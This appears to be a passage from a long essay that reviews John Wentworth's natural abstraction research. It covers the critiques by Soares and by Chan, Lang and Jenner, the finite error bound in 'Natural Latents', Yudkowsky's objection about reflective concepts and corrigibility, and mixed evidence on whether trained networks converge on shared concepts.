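One commenter on the review, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had not felt misled. Wentworth generally told them that the field was at an early stage and the mathematics was not yet robust. The commenter acknowledged that someone who knew only the posts might have gotten a different impression. Soares had heard similar caveats and still thought Wentworth oversold his results, partly because Wentworth did not seem to understand their limits. Wentworth replied that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of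 extending the results to finite approximations. His posts also contain caveats about rigor and unresolved limits, but a reader could take them all seriously and still believe that the result about small summaries was nearly proved. When Chan, Lang and Jenner quoted the "basically proven" passage, Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much.

### Infinite limits and informal proofs

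Chan, Lang and Jenner had another reason to distrust infinite limits. They argued that most useful concepts involve information that travels some distance and then disappears. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has drowned it out in another galaxy, and nothing of it will remain at the heat death. A theory of what survives forever would miss such concepts even in a world with infinitely many windows. They suggested asking instead whether abstractions fall into separate scales or blend gradually into one another.

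They formally proved the Telephone theorem and gKPD about a year and a half after Wentworth posted his sketches. The claims about resampling remained informal, and it was still unclear in what sense the process converges. Wentworth had hoped a mathematician would formalize his work, but none had appeared, and the three argued that researchers should not count on others to do this for them.

Wentworth accepted most of this. He said finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months. He had relied on intuitions from physics when he assumed that constraints which become exact in the limit would also be few, and he now thought this "arguably not true in general at all". But he defended his informal style. He had known the theory would need finite approximations without knowing how to handle them, and he saw no point in adding rigor to a version he expected to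 replace. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work defensible well beyond what helps them find the truth.

One of the three replied that he had not realized Wentworth saw his results this way. The posts had led him to think that a large part of the theory was done, whereas he expected most of the work to lie in finding nontrivial statements about finite systems. He agreed with Wentworth about academia, but thought that more precision would also have led to true results faster. The history of gKPD supports him, since Wentworth confused Θ with G and announced a proof that failed. Writing out the definitions and steps in full is a good way to catch both mistakes. The resampling theorem supports Wentworth, because even a flawless proof of it would have no useful consequence for finitely many copies of a coin. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had turned out to be harder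 than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

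## Whether different minds must share concepts

A theorem that worked for finitely many windows would not have settled Soares's larger doubt, which was whether different minds would use the same concepts. Near the end of the review, he guessed that energy is an unusually tidy case and that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other concepts. Which of them a mind used would be "highly contingent on specifics of its architecture, training, and objectives". He thought mastering the subject would still be useful, but he was much less optimistic than Wentworth that it would yield a workable description of human values.

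After reading a draft of the review, Wentworth told Soares that he had written *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) largely in response to Soares on this point. A general-purpose search takes a description of almost any problem and looks for a plan that solves it. Even a mind with one fixed goal can use one, because reaching that goal means solving many smaller problems, each of which becomes a temporary goal. To search efficiently, the mind needs rules of thumb, and Wentworth argued that these depend mostly on the environment and carry over from one goal to another. For example, someone crossing a city needs to know about bridges and traffic jams whether she is going to a hospital or a cinema.

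Wentworth has made a similar point about games in which the players learn the winning condition only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information and build tools that would help with almost any winning condition. A mind in that position has reason to learn concepts that serve many goals.

If this is right, a mind's objectives affect its concepts less than Soares supposed. Its architecture and training may still affect them a good deal. For example, a traveller who can fly has little use for the concept of a bridge, even if she is going to the same hospital as someone who can't.

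Soares and Wentworth were closer on human values than the review suggests. Wentworth distinguished the things people care about, such as trees and other people, from human values themselves. Before the review appeared, he had assigned at least 85 percent probability to the claim that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions. He called himself agnostic about whether human values are also natural abstractions. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be, though he was not very confident about them either.

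### A guarantee of translation

In his later work, Wentworth asked when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagined two agents, again called Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the agent's model, and the two agents may use quite different ones. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

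- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions in one chunk provide almost no information about the motions in the other.

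If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that also mediates between the parts. Each part reveals Alice's latent, so it is information the parts share. Bob's latent mediates between the parts, so it must contain everything they share, including Alice's latent. If Bob's latent is natural too, the same argument works in reverse, and the two are equivalent.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more from it about X₂. He can equally use X₂. To be a function of whatever Bob chooses, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

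Wentworth gave another example in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue with Oliver Habryka. A medieval scholar believes that oaks resemble one another because of a mysterious essence, which he could in principle discover by examining some oaks. A modern biologist attributes the resemblance to the typical oak genome, which she can estimate from a few trees. If the essence accounts for everything that oaks have in common, it must include the genome, even though the scholar has never heard of genes.

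### Ten noisy copies

Unlike the resampling theorem, this result applies to finite systems and comes with an error bound. For two parts, the bound is

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁ ; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

A is Alice's latent and B is Bob's. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. The first term on the right is the information the parts still share given Bob's latent, so it measures how far his latent is from perfect mediation. The other two terms measure how far each part is from fully revealing Alice's latent.

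In the hidden-coin example, each copy reports the result correctly 90 percent of the time, and Alice's latent is the result itself. The copies are independent given the result, so mediation is perfect. But a single copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result. With one copy as X₁ and another as X₂, the bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the result contains only one bit.

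The bound improves quickly if each part is a batch of copies. Five copies leave about 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the coin on average, so with two batches of five, any latent of Bob's that explains the connection between the batches must leave at most 0.09 bits. With two batches of 25, it must leave less than two millionths of a bit. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping copies this way because their general error bound gets worse as the number of separate parts grows.

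There is now a theorem that applies to finitely many windows, as Soares had asked for. It doesn't provide a way to find a natural latent, and many systems have none. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity takes the same value in both parts and accounts for everything else they have in common. The theorem also doesn't limit the latent's size. If X₁ and X₂ are perfect photocopies of a document, the natural latent is the whole document, as it was for the Telephone theorem.

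The coin is also an easy case because its result is either heads or tails. In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

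Neither the winner nor the bias is a natural latent here. Both batches usually reveal the winner, but given the winner, they still share nearly three bits of information. The exact bias explains everything the batches share, but no number of flips reveals all its endless digits. Rounding the bias coarsely leaves some of the shared information unexplained, and rounding it finely means the batches often give different values. More flips don't solve this, because they measure the bias better but also reveal finer differences in it. Wentworth and Lorell list the bias of a die among their intuitive examples of natural latents, but by their formal definition it is at best a rough one.

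### What Alice and Bob must already share

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about the predictions, and even a modest disagreement can lead to very different latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two records, each a million random bits long. Alice is almost sure that they are identical, Bob is almost sure that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's view one chance in 2⁵⁰. Before they see the records, Alice's natural latent contains about a million bits, while Bob's contains none. Yet their forecasts are only about 50 bits apart by the measure the paper uses for its errors, and Bob would adopt Alice's view if the first hundred bits of the records matched.

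Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed why this matters with two particles on a line, both left of its midpoint or both right of it. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side the pair is on, so that fact is redundant. A physicist might instead describe the pair by its center of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The side can't be inferred from the displacement, so the redundancy disappears, although both descriptions contain the same information.

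Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors some divisions over others, because things mainly affect what is near them. He said that no creature's senses mix data from five distant patches of space, and that how a mind describes the inside of a single patch makes no difference to the theory. One of the three was not convinced. He thought the center of mass and the displacement were a perfectly reasonable description, and pointed out that many small local changes of variable can add up to one that involves a whole system.

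The choice of parts also matters for Soares's forecast. For any two given parts, all exact natural latents are equivalent, but the world contains an immense number of pairs of parts. Wentworth's examples include the typical features of a 2009 Toyota Corolla, and Habryka asked about a social security number carved into oak trees. Wentworth said that a number carved into enough oaks would become part of the natural concept of an oak, but that two trees would not be enough if the concept had to survive the loss of more than one tree. This fits Soares's guess that there are very many natural abstractions, and the theorem does not determine which of them a mind will use.

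A mind might not use natural latents at all. Habryka pointed out in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that a system could predict a gas's behavior from an enormous precomputed table, without any latent that connects distant chunks of the gas. Wentworth agreed. He said there were reasons to expect useful models to contain such latents, but called that "a separate story".

*Natural Latents* gives a short version of that explanation. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass only a little information from one stage of its prediction to the next will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that must keep working when some of its inputs fail will tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell present these as intuitions and say that convergence was not the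 paper's main subject.

Even a translation that is guaranteed to exist may be hard to carry out. If Bob's latent is a copy of X₁, then Alice's latent is a function of it only in the sense that one could calculate the temperature of a gas from a list of its particles' motions. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the more extreme case of functions that scramble a message without losing any information, but that nobody can feasibly reverse. A theory based only on amounts of information treats the scrambled and unscrambled versions as the same. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said it had become his main work. The 2025 theorem is also based only on amounts of information, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone could feasibly work out Alice's concept from Bob's.

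### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Yudkowsky gave a more specific version of the worry about human values in a 2024 exchange with Wentworth. He expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours fairly well when they are used only to predict nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. This was milder than his 2022 description of an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". But he expected less resemblance in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them.

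His example was the concept "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on how much effort a human brain has to make, though people tend to treat easiness as a property of the thing itself. An AI that has nothing like effort may lack the concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky thought that human values and corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, were heavily reflective.

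This objection would stand even if everything in *Natural Latents* were correct. Alice's guarantee concerns parts of a world that she and Bob both observe and predict. When a concept's boundary depends on how Alice herself works, Bob has no reason to draw the same boundary unless he is modelling her.

Wentworth gave a full answer a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" the way people do. But he argued that people are part of the environment, so an AI that needs to predict them may find the human version of the concept useful. Researchers could then use the concept, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about it or apply it to itself.

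Another participant in the discussion had made a similar argument about values. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI that predicts people may represent what they are trying to value, even when they describe it badly and fail to live up to it. A critic replied that what people say they value differs greatly from what they pursue, and that neither may extend coherently to unfamiliar circumstances. If so, an AI could model people very well without containing a set of values that anyone could safely give it as a goal.

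Wentworth also thought the first uses of a strong AI should need few reflective concepts. He had in mind hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded human minds, and usually did not picture people talking to the system in ordinary language. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore less pressing for Wentworth's purposes, but only because these uses require less of natural abstractions than describing human values would.

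Wentworth disagreed more directly about corrigibility. Yudkowsky defines it by imagining an AI that builds another AI, knows it may have made mistakes, and asks how it would want its creation to behave. Wentworth granted that this description is extremely reflective, but said the behavior it picks out might not be, just as describing a rock as "whatever I am thinking of" doesn't make the rock depend on anyone's thoughts. He suspected that corrigibility is close to the way a sensible agent pursues a subgoal, without wrecking the larger plan the subgoal serves. He had not shown that the two are the same, and said only that corrigibility "maybe" has this simple core.

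Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed less about shared concepts than about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hoped instead to redirect an AI's internal search toward a chosen target, which would work only if the target were among the AI's own concepts. For Wentworth, the question of which concepts an AI has therefore comes first.

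### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence from existing minds already shows a high degree of convergence. They point out that people understand one another's words, and that researchers have found many structures inside neural networks that seem to match human concepts. Engineers can also graft or merge parts of separately trained networks and get something that works. They cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues as a sign that modern networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

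Chan, Lang and Jenner had found the evidence more mixed. Separately trained image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in 2015, Li and colleagues found that some features appeared in one network but not in others. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently on later tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to compose elements of mathematical groups, a task similar to addition. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when their architecture and the order of their training data were the same.

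The last result supports Soares's forecast and suggests that chance belongs on his list too, at least for small networks on an artificial task. The evidence of convergence has a different weakness, which is that most large networks learn from text and pictures made by people, who chose what to write about and photograph. A network trained on them might pick up human concepts because the data are full of them, even if a mind that learned from raw physical measurements would not.

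Wentworth's original plan would avoid this problem by training different systems on a simulated physical world and comparing what they learned with summaries calculated in advance. Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that no major test had taken place nearly two years after he announced the project. Wentworth said he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He was wary of larger experiments because he was still working out the details of the theory, and for those details it was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

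One reviewer thought the theory needed a fuller treatment of learning. Whether all minds learn the same abstractions depends partly on which abstractions a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation. A natural latent that takes too many examples to discover, or too long to compute, will not appear in any actual mind, however well it satisfies the two conditions.

Few other researchers have taken up the work. Wentworth told Habryka that "close to zero" people had usefully built on his technical results, and that he hoped to learn more from making simple products than from other people's comments. One of the three critics later wrote that people discussed natural abstractions much less than they had in 2023. He still stood by the criticisms, but regretted not making clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than his own view.

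In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as "a first step". The paper reports no experiment on a trained network, and its only worked calculation is about Carol's coin.
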